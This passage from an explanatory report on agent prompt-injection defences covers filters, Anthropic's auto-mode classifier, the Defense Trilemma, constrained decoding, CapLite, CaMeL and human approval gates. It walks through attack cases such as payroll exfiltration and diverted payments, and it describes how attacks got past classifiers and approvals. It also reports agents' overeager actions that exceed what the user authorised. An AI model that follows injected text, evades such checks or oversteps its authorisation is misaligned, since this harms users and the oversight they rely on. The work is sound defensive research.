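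In a separate test on AgentDojo's Workspace tasks with the model Qwen3-Max, Zhang and colleagues compared AgentSentry, which lets the agent continue after a suspected attack, with a version that detected attacks in the same way but ended the task. Neither let any attack succeed, but utility under attack was 92% with AgentSentry and 55% with the version that stopped. Much of the utility lost to filtering may therefore be due to how filters respond to a suspected attack.

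No attack succeeded in AgentSentry's own tests of 949 cases per model, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39% on the same kind of case. Judging by the percentages, each of the three types of attack ran on a different part of the benchmark, so the averages don't show how every attack does on every task. In harder tests by the same group, 11 of 96 attacks spread over longer tasks succeeded, as did 2 of 19 adaptive attacks that had worked on an undefended agent.

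AgentSentry's re-runs take time. On harmless tasks with Qwen3-Max, it raised the average duration from 17 to 38 seconds and the number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0, and it used 2.5 times as many tokens. Simpler filters add less overhead. The Sanitizer needs one extra model call per tool result. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that it used 2.67 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, since it writes out each result again, but only about half as many input tokens, presumably because the agent then processes shorter texts for the rest of the task.

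### Anthropic's two layers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that replaces most requests for human approval with filters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers. A probe scans each tool result for text that looks like an injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning that the agent should be suspicious of the text and return to the user's request. A second model, the classifier, evaluates the agent's proposed actions before they take effect.

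The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results so that an attacker's text cannot reach the classifier, and removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot bias it toward approval. Anthropic also tried a version that receives only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

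To save time and money, many actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing files within the project. The rest go through two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs on the side of blocking, and the classifier reasons at length only about the actions that this check flags. Anthropic measured the effect on three sets of actions:

| Error | Quick check only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
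| False blocks among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real "overeager" actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action, such as deleting shared files during a tidy-up, is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The classifier's slower stage almost eliminated false blocks but let more of the dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action.

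A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. A false block usually leads to only one retry, so auto mode can make some without causing the whole task to fail.

### Attack rates with and without safeguards

Anthropic has published attack success rates with and without filters for several models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from an earlier browser test than the others. The newer models ran with extended thinking on.

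| Test | Model | Filters | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier browser test | Opus 4.5 | Improved classifiers | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | Probe and action classifier | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Browser | Opus 5 | Probe and action classifier | 3.70% | 0% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | Probe only | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Coding | Opus 5 | Probe only | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | Probe only | 7.14% | 5.11% |
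| Computer use | Opus 5 | Probe only | 0.54% | 0.25% |

The quality of the filter makes a large difference. Anthropic's original browser safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. The improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4% against an attacker with 100 attempts in each environment, which Anthropic still called a meaningful risk.

In the newer browser test, the probe and classifier together nearly eliminated successful attacks, even on Opus 4.8, which was easy to hijack without them. The probe alone had a more modest effect in the coding and computer-use tests. For one model, Mythos 5, it made almost no difference in the coding test (0.45% without it and 0.41% with it). This suggests that checking actions adds a good deal, but exactly how much is unclear because the tests used different attacks and tasks.

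The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws an optimistic conclusion from Anthropic's finding of no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. At 95% confidence, attacks could still work in as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios. The result also covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how many harmless actions the filters blocked.

An outside test had a similar result. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Rehberger got past auto mode with Opus 5 in three or four out of every five runs. The samples were tiny, but they are enough to show that a new attack can work most of the time even if every attack in a fixed test set fails.

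### Rare attacks and false alarms

These tests contain many attacks, whereas most of what a working agent reads is harmless. Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 tool results a day, 10 of which contain an injection. A result filter detects 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results. On an average day:

```
injections caught   = 10 x 0.95            = 9.5
injections missed   = 10 x 0.05            = 0.5
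false alarms        = 9,990 x 0.01         = 99.9
real share of alarms = 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9)  = 8.7%
```

The filter raises about 100 false alarms for every 9 or 10 injections it catches, and it still misses one injection every two days. More than nine in ten of its alarms are false, even though it is right about 99% of the time.

The burden depends on what happens after an alarm. If an employee spends three minutes on each one, the reviews take about five and a half hours a day. If the filter deletes whatever it flags, the agents lose about 100 harmless results a day, and some of their tasks will fail. Adding a warning, as Anthropic's probe does, makes a false alarm much less disruptive, but the injection still reaches the model, which may follow it.

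Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but would usually miss more attacks. Suppose the company's filter had the same error rates as Anthropic's full classifier, 0.4% false blocks and 17% misses. Anthropic measured these rates on actions, so they are only an illustration here. False alarms would fall from about 100 a day to 40, and missed injections would rise from 0.5 a day to 1.7. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage a missed injection does.

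### The Defense Trilemma

Better engineering can improve these error rates, but there may also be limits that no filter can overcome. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove one such limit for defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Let `f(x)` measure how unsafe the model's response to prompt `x` is, with any score below a threshold `t` counting as safe. The defence `D` turns each prompt `x` into a new prompt `D(x)`. It might have three desirable properties:

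- **Continuity:** similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** safe prompts stay the same, so `D(x) = x` whenever `f(x) < t`.
- **Completeness:** every rewritten prompt is safe, so `f(D(x)) < t` for all `x`.

The theorem states that no defence can have all three. It assumes that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, that `f` is continuous, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it forms a single piece without gaps. (It also requires a technical condition that any two distinct prompts can be separated.)

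For example, let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with score `f(x) = x` and a threshold of 0.5. To preserve utility, the defence `D` must leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499. As these prompts approach 0.5, so do their rewrites, so continuity requires `D(0.5) = 0.5`. This rewrite scores 0.5, which is not below the threshold, so the defence is incomplete.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step, so the mathematics is sound, but this doesn't establish how much the results matter for real filters. The basic theorem guarantees only a failure exactly at the threshold, which is harmless if responses at that level are harmless. A stronger version shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but only if the unsafe score rises faster near the threshold than the defence can reduce it.

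Text is also made of separate symbols, so there is no email halfway between two that differ by one letter. Bhatt and colleagues prove another result that doesn't need continuity and applies to finite sets of prompts. If a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe one safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly an objection to a filter, because if the Sanitizer deletes the payroll order from Harlow Paper's email, the result should be identical to the email without the order. Bhatt and colleagues describe this loss of information as the way such a defence works.

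In their own experiment, they mapped how unsafe GPT-3.5-turbo's responses were across a grid of prompt types, and 66 cells were above the threshold. A simulated defence that could move a prompt by up to eight cells left none of them unsafe. The theorem didn't apply to this defence because it made sudden jumps and so wasn't continuous.

Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude many other defences from their theorem, including classifiers that reject an input, filters on the model's output, human review and safety training. The theorem therefore does not cover Task Shield's refusals or Anthropic's action classifier. The Sanitizer is closer to the defences it does cover, but a filter that deletes a whole paragraph because one word changed is not continuous in any obvious sense.

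### The four cases

Of the four attacks on the accounts assistant, the filters do best against the email with the payroll file (case 1). An instruction about payroll stands out in a supplier's email, so a result filter has a good chance of removing it. If the result filter misses it, an action filter can compare the proposed email with the user's request and detect that they are unrelated.

Filters add little protection against a malformed payment call (case 2), because the payment software will reject it anyway. They can even cause one if ParseData leaves out the account number or the Minimizer deletes it as private information, because the assistant then has nothing to put in that field.

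The diverted payment (case 3) is much harder to stop, because the email may contain no order to remove. ParseData requires an account number in the right format, which the attacker's number has. Yu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a false email address redirects a payment meant for a doctor. Task Shield would probably approve the payment too, because the user asked for an invoice to be paid. Both of the adaptive attacks that got past AgentSentry also relied on a plausible false recipient and contained no instruction for AgentSentry to detect.

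Anthropic's action classifier is more likely to block an action when the agent has filled in details itself, such as which of several jobs to cancel. But it doesn't receive the invoice, so it would have to either block every payment where the user hadn't typed the account number or let the attacker's payment through with the genuine ones. Anthropic designed the probe and the classifier to fail independently, but both could easily fail here because the email contains no suspicious instructions and the payment matches the user's request.

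A false statement in the report (case 4) is even harder for a filter to catch. ParseData can't reduce the email to a few fields if the assistant needs the full text to write the report. CheckTool would treat the claim that Harlow Paper has changed banks as safe because it doesn't prompt a tool call. An action filter wouldn't stop the assistant either, because the user asked it to write a report about Harlow Paper.

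## Schema-constrained calls

Filters have trouble detecting the diverted payment because nothing in it looks like an attack. Another approach is to restrict what the agent can do, so that ordinary code can refuse a call without having to recognise an attack. The mildest restriction is a schema, which controls only the form of a call. Stricter ones control which tools the agent may use, which values it may put in a call, and when it must commit to its actions.

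### Constrained decoding

The accounts assistant writes its payment call one token at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In constrained decoding, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the schema for the payment tool requires five fields in a fixed order, defines the account number as eight digits, and permits only GBP or EUR as the currency. The model then writes the call like this:

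1. A valid call can start only with an opening brace, so the software removes every other token and the model has no choice.
2. The software forces the field names, colons and quotation marks in the same way.
3. In the account number field, the software permits only digits until there are eight of them. The model chooses the digits.
4. In the currency field, the model gives "GBP" a probability of 50%, "pounds" 45% and "EUR" 5%. The software removes "pounds", which leaves GBP with 0.50 / 0.55, or 91%, and EUR with 9%.
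5. The software permits the closing brace only when all five fields are present.

According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), if the software applies the rules exactly, every completed output is guaranteed to have the declared structure, but the model may not finish, and the output may not mean the right thing. In the payment example, the finished call will have every field, the right types and a permitted currency, but it can still contain the attacker's account number, which also has eight digits.

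The checking need not slow the model down much. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, do most of the work in advance and report speeds close to those of unconstrained generation.

### What a fixed format costs

Forcing a format can make the content worse. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, trace this to steps where the model gives little probability to any permitted token. They call the total probability of the permitted tokens the feasible mass and measure the distortion at each step as:

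```
distortion = log(1 / feasible mass)
```

In the currency example, the feasible mass is 0.55 and the distortion is about 0.6. If the model was about to write a sentence of explanation and gave the opening brace a probability of only 1%, the distortion would be about 4.6. These distortions add up over the whole output.

A model that must give its answer first also can't write out its reasoning beforehand. In one example, a constrained model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14, the value of x. To address this, Reddy and colleagues let the model write an unconstrained draft first and then produce the structured output with the draft in its context. Across six models and four reasoning tests, this raised the average share of answers that were both valid and correct from 32.9% to 43.5%. The accounts assistant would probably lose less accuracy, because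 copying an account number from an invoice takes less reasoning than algebra.

A more serious failure can occur when an agent has to call tools and also give its final answer in a fixed format. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested seven models with tools alone, with an answer schema alone, and with both. With tools alone, every model called them in every run, but the six open-weight models never did when they also had to follow the schema. Some returned empty fields or made up search results, and some wrote in the answer that they needed to search.

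Li and colleagues traced the cause to the software that ran the models, which applied the answer schema to everything the model wrote, including any attempt to call a tool. Qwen models begin a tool call with a marker that starts with an angle bracket, a character the software never allowed. Better prompts or training could not help, because the software removed the marker after the model had assigned its probabilities. Neither fine-tuning on 6,000 examples nor a setting that made tool use compulsory raised the rate of tool calls above zero.

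The remedy is to run the model in two passes, first with tools but no answer schema, then with the answer schema and the first pass's results but no tools. This brought both tool use and valid answers to 100%, but required another round of generation and more tokens. The experiment was small, with five runs per model in each condition, and Li and colleagues traced the cause only for Qwen's format in one serving program. GPT-5.4-mini, the one closed model, called tools in every run even when it had both tools and an answer schema, so the problem seems to be how some software combines the two rather than schemas in general.

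Applying the schema to the tool call itself can help small models greatly. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* that these models often call nonexistent tools with plausible names. A schema that lists the valid names makes this impossible. On RoTBench, a test with 568 tools, the schema raised the share of cases in which Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool from 49.5% to 78.1%. The share in which the model also identified the right parameters rose only from 20.0% to 31.4%.

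The same method lowered the accuracy of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B from 83.6% to 60.9% on the Reliability part of MetaTool, another benchmark, which tests whether a model recognises that no available tool suits the request. Lee and colleagues think that a list of tool names biases the model towards choosing one even when none is appropriate. However, Qwen2.5-7B's score barely changed, and Llama3.2-3B's rose from 43.6% to 72.3%. Developers should still test for such a drop, since an agent that picks a tool when none fits may do something that nobody asked for.

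### Restricting tools and values

A tool allow-list limits the agent to the tools its task needs. To pay Harlow Paper and write a report, the assistant has to read emails and files, make payments and save reports, but it doesn't need to send email. If the software switches off the email tool for this task, no injection can make the assistant email the payroll file to a stranger.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), who wrote the design-patterns paper that Willison discusses, describe an extreme version called the action selector. The model translates a request into one of a few prepared actions and never receives the results. A customer service agent might send a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the password settings. Poisoned tool results cannot affect such an agent, but it also cannot do tasks that require reading a tool's output, such as the one involving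 Harlow Paper's invoice.

An allow-list protects less when the permitted tools are flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

An argument policy covers some of these cases by checking values. The office might cap payments at £5,000 and permit them only to the accounts of verified suppliers. Constrained decoding could enforce the second rule if the schema listed those accounts as the only permitted values. Either way, somebody has to keep the list up to date, and a new supplier can't be paid until they add its account.

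### Values from the user's own request

An agent restricted to a list of verified suppliers can still pay one the user never mentioned. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents that run on small language models. A value that determines whom or what an action affects must appear in the user's request.

CapLite, published in November 2026, derives its rules from the tools' names, descriptions and schemas. It uses verbs such as "get" and "pay" to separate tools that read data from tools that change something. In a tool that changes something, every argument is an authority field unless it is free text, a date or time, or a choice from a fixed set of options. Recipients, accounts, amounts and file identifiers are all authority fields. CapLite handles a request as follows:

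1. A planner sees only the request and the tool descriptions. It commits to a list of actions and leaves placeholders for values it doesn't know.
2. A reader looks up information with read-only tools.
3. For each placeholder, ordinary code collects candidate values from the results and discards any authority value that is not in the request. The model picks one of the remaining candidates and cannot write a value of its own.
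4. The model writes any free text, such as the body of a message.
5. Before each action, code checks that every authority value exactly matches something in the request. A request that mentions 100 does not authorise a payment of 1. If the agent found a value only in a tool result, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

Xu and colleagues tested CapLite on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. The table compares CapLite with CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance.

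| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

The score of zero follows from the design, because code enforces the rule whatever the model has read. This makes it stronger evidence than a zero on a fixed set of attacks usually is. Two other kinds of attack, which Xu and colleagues wrote specifically against CapLite, also failed every time. The total excludes 20 cases per model in which the attacker only wants a sentence to appear in the agent's final answer, which CapLite does not try to prevent.

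CapLite completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. Most of the loss came from the small models' weak planning. In 43% of failures, the planner had committed to the wrong actions or left some out. Only 8% failed mainly because CapLite had to ask the user about a value. (Nobody was there to answer, so these counted as failures.)

A more capable model would plan better, but the rule about values might then reduce its utility more. Xu and colleagues measured this effect by removing the final check and the filter on candidate values for eight models. Average benign utility rose by 5.6 points. It rose by about 11 points for the two models that did best with CapLite, Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-32B, and fell slightly for the weakest model. Without the check and the filter, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

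### Fixing the plan before reading

The final restriction makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, as CapLite's planner does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe three main versions. In plan-then-execute, the agent writes a fixed list of tool calls and carries them out in order. The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models, as FIDES does. A privileged model plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. In code-then-execute, the plan is a computer program.

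CaMeL uses the third version. For the Harlow Paper request, its privileged model might write a program along these lines:

```
invoice = find_invoice("Harlow Paper")
details = quarantined_model("Find account, amount, reference", invoice)
pay_supplier("Harlow Paper Ltd", details)
save_report(quarantined_model("Describe this invoice", invoice))
```

Nothing in the invoice can add a line to this program. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks those records against each tool's policy before calling it.

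*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. This loss is modest, but keeping it small requires a model that can write working programs. Xu and colleagues' small models often could not. With the worst of them, Granite-4.2-8B, CaMeL had no program it could run in 68% of attempts. CaMeL's average benign utility was therefore less than half that of the undefended agents, although very few attacks succeeded. Repeated attempts to repair faulty programs also explain part of its high token use.

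A fixed plan suits some jobs better than others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little capability, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer try another query when the first results don't answer the question.

Fixing the plan does not protect the values that go into it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* points out that an injection cannot add a call to a dual LLM agent but can make the quarantined model return a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. Without a policy on where account numbers may come from, the program above would pay whatever account the quarantined model found in the invoice.

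If the plan can change, tying values to the request doesn't stop an attacker from adding an action that uses only values the user mentioned. When Xu and colleagues let CapLite's planner add actions after reading tool results, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. An agent that makes consequential calls therefore needs a fixed plan as well as values tied to the request.

### Limiting untrusted text to typed data

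The planning model sometimes needs information from untrusted text. A coding agent, for example, cannot fix a bug without information from the bug report. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model pass information to the planning model only as whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values or choices from a list the developer has written. None of these can contain a new instruction. A schema enforces the types, and a limit on the number of values makes it harder for an attacker to encode a message in them.

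Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way:

- A shopping agent reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model sees only the median scores and the number of reviews, so a single malicious review has little influence.
- A scheduling agent turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots.
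- A coding agent turns a bug report into a bug category, file numbers and line numbers. The privileged model then examines those parts of the code itself.

Attack success fell to zero for all three. However, Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that only supply false information. An attacker's account number or an inflated amount would pass because both are just numbers.

Limiting the model to choices from a list can give more protection. The quarantined model could identify which supplier on the office's list had sent the invoice, and ordinary code could look up the account. An attacker might still cause a payment to the wrong supplier or for the wrong amount, but could not introduce a new account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar design for finding invoices in a folder. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice, so at worst a malicious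 file is wrongly included.

Short pieces of text are harder to classify. The same paper suggests that a coding agent could safely use descriptions of outside software if they had to follow a strict format, for instance one that limits names to 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is safe, because even a name that short could influence the agent.

### Who writes the rules

Someone has to decide which values each tool may accept. Girrens and Wang note in *SPA* (2026) that CaMeL's guarantees depend on people writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. The accounts assistant has only a few tools, but AgentDojo has 74, and a large company's agents may have many more.

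Some systems have the agent's own model write the rules for each request, and Xu and colleagues tested three of them. In Progent, the model writes a policy on which calls to allow. In IPIGuard, it writes a graph of planned calls, and in DRIFT, a planned sequence with conditions on the arguments. Attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models with Progent, 13 with IPIGuard and 11 with DRIFT.

Progent's policies were loose enough to let through 676 attacks, yet strict enough to reduce benign utility from 59.4% to 43.8%. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate with Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. The larger models were easier to hijack without a defence, and the policies they wrote did not make up for this. The original work on these systems mainly used large commercial models, which may write better policies than any tested here.

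CapLite needs no hand-written policy, but its automatic rules are crude. It blocks any tool it cannot classify, so a tool named and described with a verb on neither of its lists, such as "process", would not work. It also does not treat dates and times as authority fields, so an attacker's text could change when a payment goes out.

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, replaces detailed policies with information-flow control, under one general rule that less trusted data may not influence an action requiring more trust. SPA fixes the whole plan in advance and checks it against this rule before running anything. Using one general rule takes less work than writing a policy for every tool, but it cannot express exceptions as precisely.

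### When the right value is in untrusted text

The general rule makes the agent less useful because many ordinary tasks depend on outside data. With the rule on, no attacks succeeded against SPA on AgentDojo, but benign utility fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang found that most of the loss came from plans that passed untrusted tool results to actions requiring more trust.

The main example for SPA is close to the Harlow Paper case. A user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember the details, then on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker changed the account number, the danger lasts until the payment, so SPA stores each piece of data with its level of trust. On a version of AgentDojo with several linked requests, SPA kept attack success to 0.2%, but benign utility fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. A genuine invoice from outside gets the same low level of trust as a forged one, so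 SPA would also refuse to use it to pay a real supplier.

Xu and colleagues considered relaxing their rule when a record clearly matched the request. If the user named a file, for instance, CapLite could accept the identifier of any file with that name. This changed benign utility by at most about three points in either direction. Attackers could also exploit the change by planting a record with the same name, and these attacks succeeded in 23 of 103 tests. Xu and colleagues abandoned the idea because a matching name doesn't show who created the record.

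The agent could instead get the value from a source that the attacker cannot edit, such as the office's supplier records. If no such source has it, the agent has to ask a person, and the rule then works as an approval gate.

### The four cases

The table shows whether each restriction, used alone, would stop the four attacks on the accounts assistant.

| Restriction | Payroll email (case 1) | Malformed call (case 2) | Diverted payment (case 3) | False report (case 4) |
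|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tool allow-list | If the task needs no email | No | No | No |
| Argument policy | If it limits recipients | If it rejects missing values | If it lists verified accounts | No |
| Values from the request | Yes | If it rejects missing values | Yes, but the user must supply details | No |
| Fixed plan | If the plan includes no email | No | No | No |

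The payroll email is harder to rule out if the user has also asked the assistant to send Harlow Paper a confirmation, because the email tool is then on the allow-list and the plan includes one email. An attacker cannot add a second email to a fixed plan but may be able to influence the contents of the first.

A schema prevents malformed payment calls, but it can hide an error that would otherwise be obvious. If the assistant never found Harlow Paper's account number, constrained decoding will still make it write eight digits. A safer schema would let the model report that a value is missing, so that the software could stop the payment.

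Tying values to the user's request stops the diverted payment because the user never typed the attacker's account number. But the user typed only the supplier's name, so CapLite would also have to ask the user about the genuine account number, the amount and the invoice reference. A list of verified accounts is more practical for regular suppliers, although the amount would still come from the invoice.

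None of the restrictions stops the false statement about Harlow Paper's bank, because the report is free text. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, an attacker wrote a review that only tried to get a particular sentence into the final answer. Both CapLite and the undefended agent repeated the sentence. CaMeL did not, because its privileged model never read the review. The same separation would not help with the invoice report, since some model has to read the invoice to describe it.

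The office could replace the report with a form with fields only for the supplier, amount, date and reference. The assistant would then have nowhere to claim that Harlow Paper had changed banks, but it also couldn't mention a disputed charge or a missing delivery, which the user might need to know about.

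## Human approval

Some of the restrictions in the last section end by asking a person for confirmation, for example of an account number in CapLite. Approval gates rely on that person's judgement, which can draw on information that is unavailable to any filter or schema, such as a recent phone call with Harlow Paper. But answering takes time, and people approve many requests that they should reject.

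### How an approval gate works

Suppose the accounts assistant proposes to pay Harlow Paper £4,180. A gate handles the call like this:

1. The software checks the call against a rule that determines when to ask, and this payment meets the rule.
2. The software stops execution and stores the call exactly as the model wrote it.
3. A clerk receives a request showing the payee, account number, amount and reference.
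4. The clerk approves or rejects the call. Some systems also let the clerk correct it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has a "return of control" option for changing a call's parameters before it runs.
5. If the clerk approves, the software confirms that the call still matches the stored copy and executes it. If the clerk rejects it, the software tells the agent, which may try something else.

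The simplest approach is to require approval for every call. The Harlow Paper task would then produce at least four requests: to search the inbox, open the invoice, make the payment and save the report. A trigger based on severity requires approval only for calls that could do serious damage, which here means the payment. With taint tracking, approval can be limited further to consequential calls that the agent chose after reading untrusted text, such as this payment.

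Xiang and colleagues argue that ambiguity is an even more fundamental reason than risk to ask the user. If a user wants a summary of all urgent emails, even a perfect model cannot determine what that user considers urgent.

Approval gates are common in commercial products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found them in 15 of 21 production systems. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could not inspect and had little control over. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval for every action its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings for the browser it controlled.

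An approval request also has to contain the information the decision depends on. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. An injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the file for the auditor. When the agent asks for permission to send it, the tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. To see the problem, the reviewer would have to know how the agent made the file.

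### Approving exactly what will run

Approval protects the office only if the agent can't change the call afterwards, for example by replacing the account number. The software therefore has to store the exact arguments the clerk approved and require new approval if any of them change.

An approved call can do something the person did not approve, even if the call is unchanged. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested this in Claude Code without an attacker. In one scenario, the user had approved a command that saves work in Git, which tracks versions of files, but a script in the project automatically added other changed files to every save. When the agent ran the command exactly as approved, it saved a file the user had not meant to include in 9 of 20 runs.

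Wang built a prototype that ties each approval to seven details: the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope and an expiry time. In tests, it stopped a second agent from using an approval given to the first and blocked reuse under a different session's identity. It made no significant difference in the Git scenario, because all seven details were correct and the unwanted effect came from the script.

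A payment request could have a similar weakness. If the clerk approves a payment to "the account on file for Harlow Paper", somebody could change the file before the payment goes out. Showing and storing the account number removes this weakness, although the number may still be wrong.

### Actions, plans and finished work

A person can approve a single action or a whole plan in advance, or review the work after the agent finishes. Approval of a single action is the last check before any harm, and by then the agent has filled in every value. This makes it the best point to catch a wrong account number, but a long job may need many such approvals.

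A person who approves an agent's plan makes one decision instead of many. A clerk reviewing a plan to pay an invoice could notice that it includes an unnecessary email, or insist that the agent take account numbers from the supplier records. But if the agent writes the plan before it reads the invoice, the plan can't contain an account number that an attacker put in the invoice, so the clerk can't question that number when approving the plan.

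People seem to engage more with plans than with individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe, but the user wanted a different approach.

Reviewing finished work interrupts nobody, and *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calls it the dominant approach in current agents. It suits the Harlow Paper report, which a clerk can correct before anyone relies on it, better than the payment, which the office may not get back. Reviewers can also run the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident in the work but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence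 that would expose a fault.

### How many bad requests people catch

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. These figures alone don't show that users are careless, since most prompts are probably for safe commands. To measure how well people review prompts, researchers have to include requests that they know are bad.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, on scalex.dev, describes a browser game created by the article's writer. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught 66.3% of the threats. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some did so by blocking nearly everything. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

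Players missed some kinds of harmful command far more often than others. They approved 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the disk, but 35.0% of commands that reached beyond the project, such as one to read stored passwords. They did worst when a familiar command ran a harmful script, approving 52.5% of these commands even though the log just above the prompt showed what the script did.

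People caught far fewer threats in a study that Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

Two smaller studies used office and everyday tasks. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass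 or reading private messages.

| Study | People reviewing | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| scalex.dev game | Over 40,000 runs | About 34% | 66.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 39% | 59.6% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |

The testers in Anthropic's study saw a bad request only once, without warning, which may explain much of the gap. The tasks also differed, so the table can't isolate the effect of rarity. Yan's figure is somewhat uncertain too, because a participant who approved the lounge pass might have wanted one. Anthropic's conditions are the most realistic of the four for an office where attacks are rare, although its testers were not protecting their own files.

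### Ten bad requests

Even a good reviewer will eventually miss something. Suppose a clerk misses only 10% of bad requests, which is better than the average in any of these studies, and judges each one independently. The formula for repeated attacks then gives:

```
chance of missing at least one in ten = 1 - 0.9^10 = 65%
```

If the clerk handles 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is bad, ten bad requests will arrive over 200 working days. A clerk who missed a third of them, like the average player in the game, would have about a 98% chance of letting at least one through.

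Real judgements are unlikely to be independent. A clerk who catches one fraudulent payment will probably examine the next few more closely, which lowers the risk. But if the clerk's misses are all of one kind, such as changed account numbers, an attacker who uses that kind will succeed the first time.

### Does approval decay into habit?

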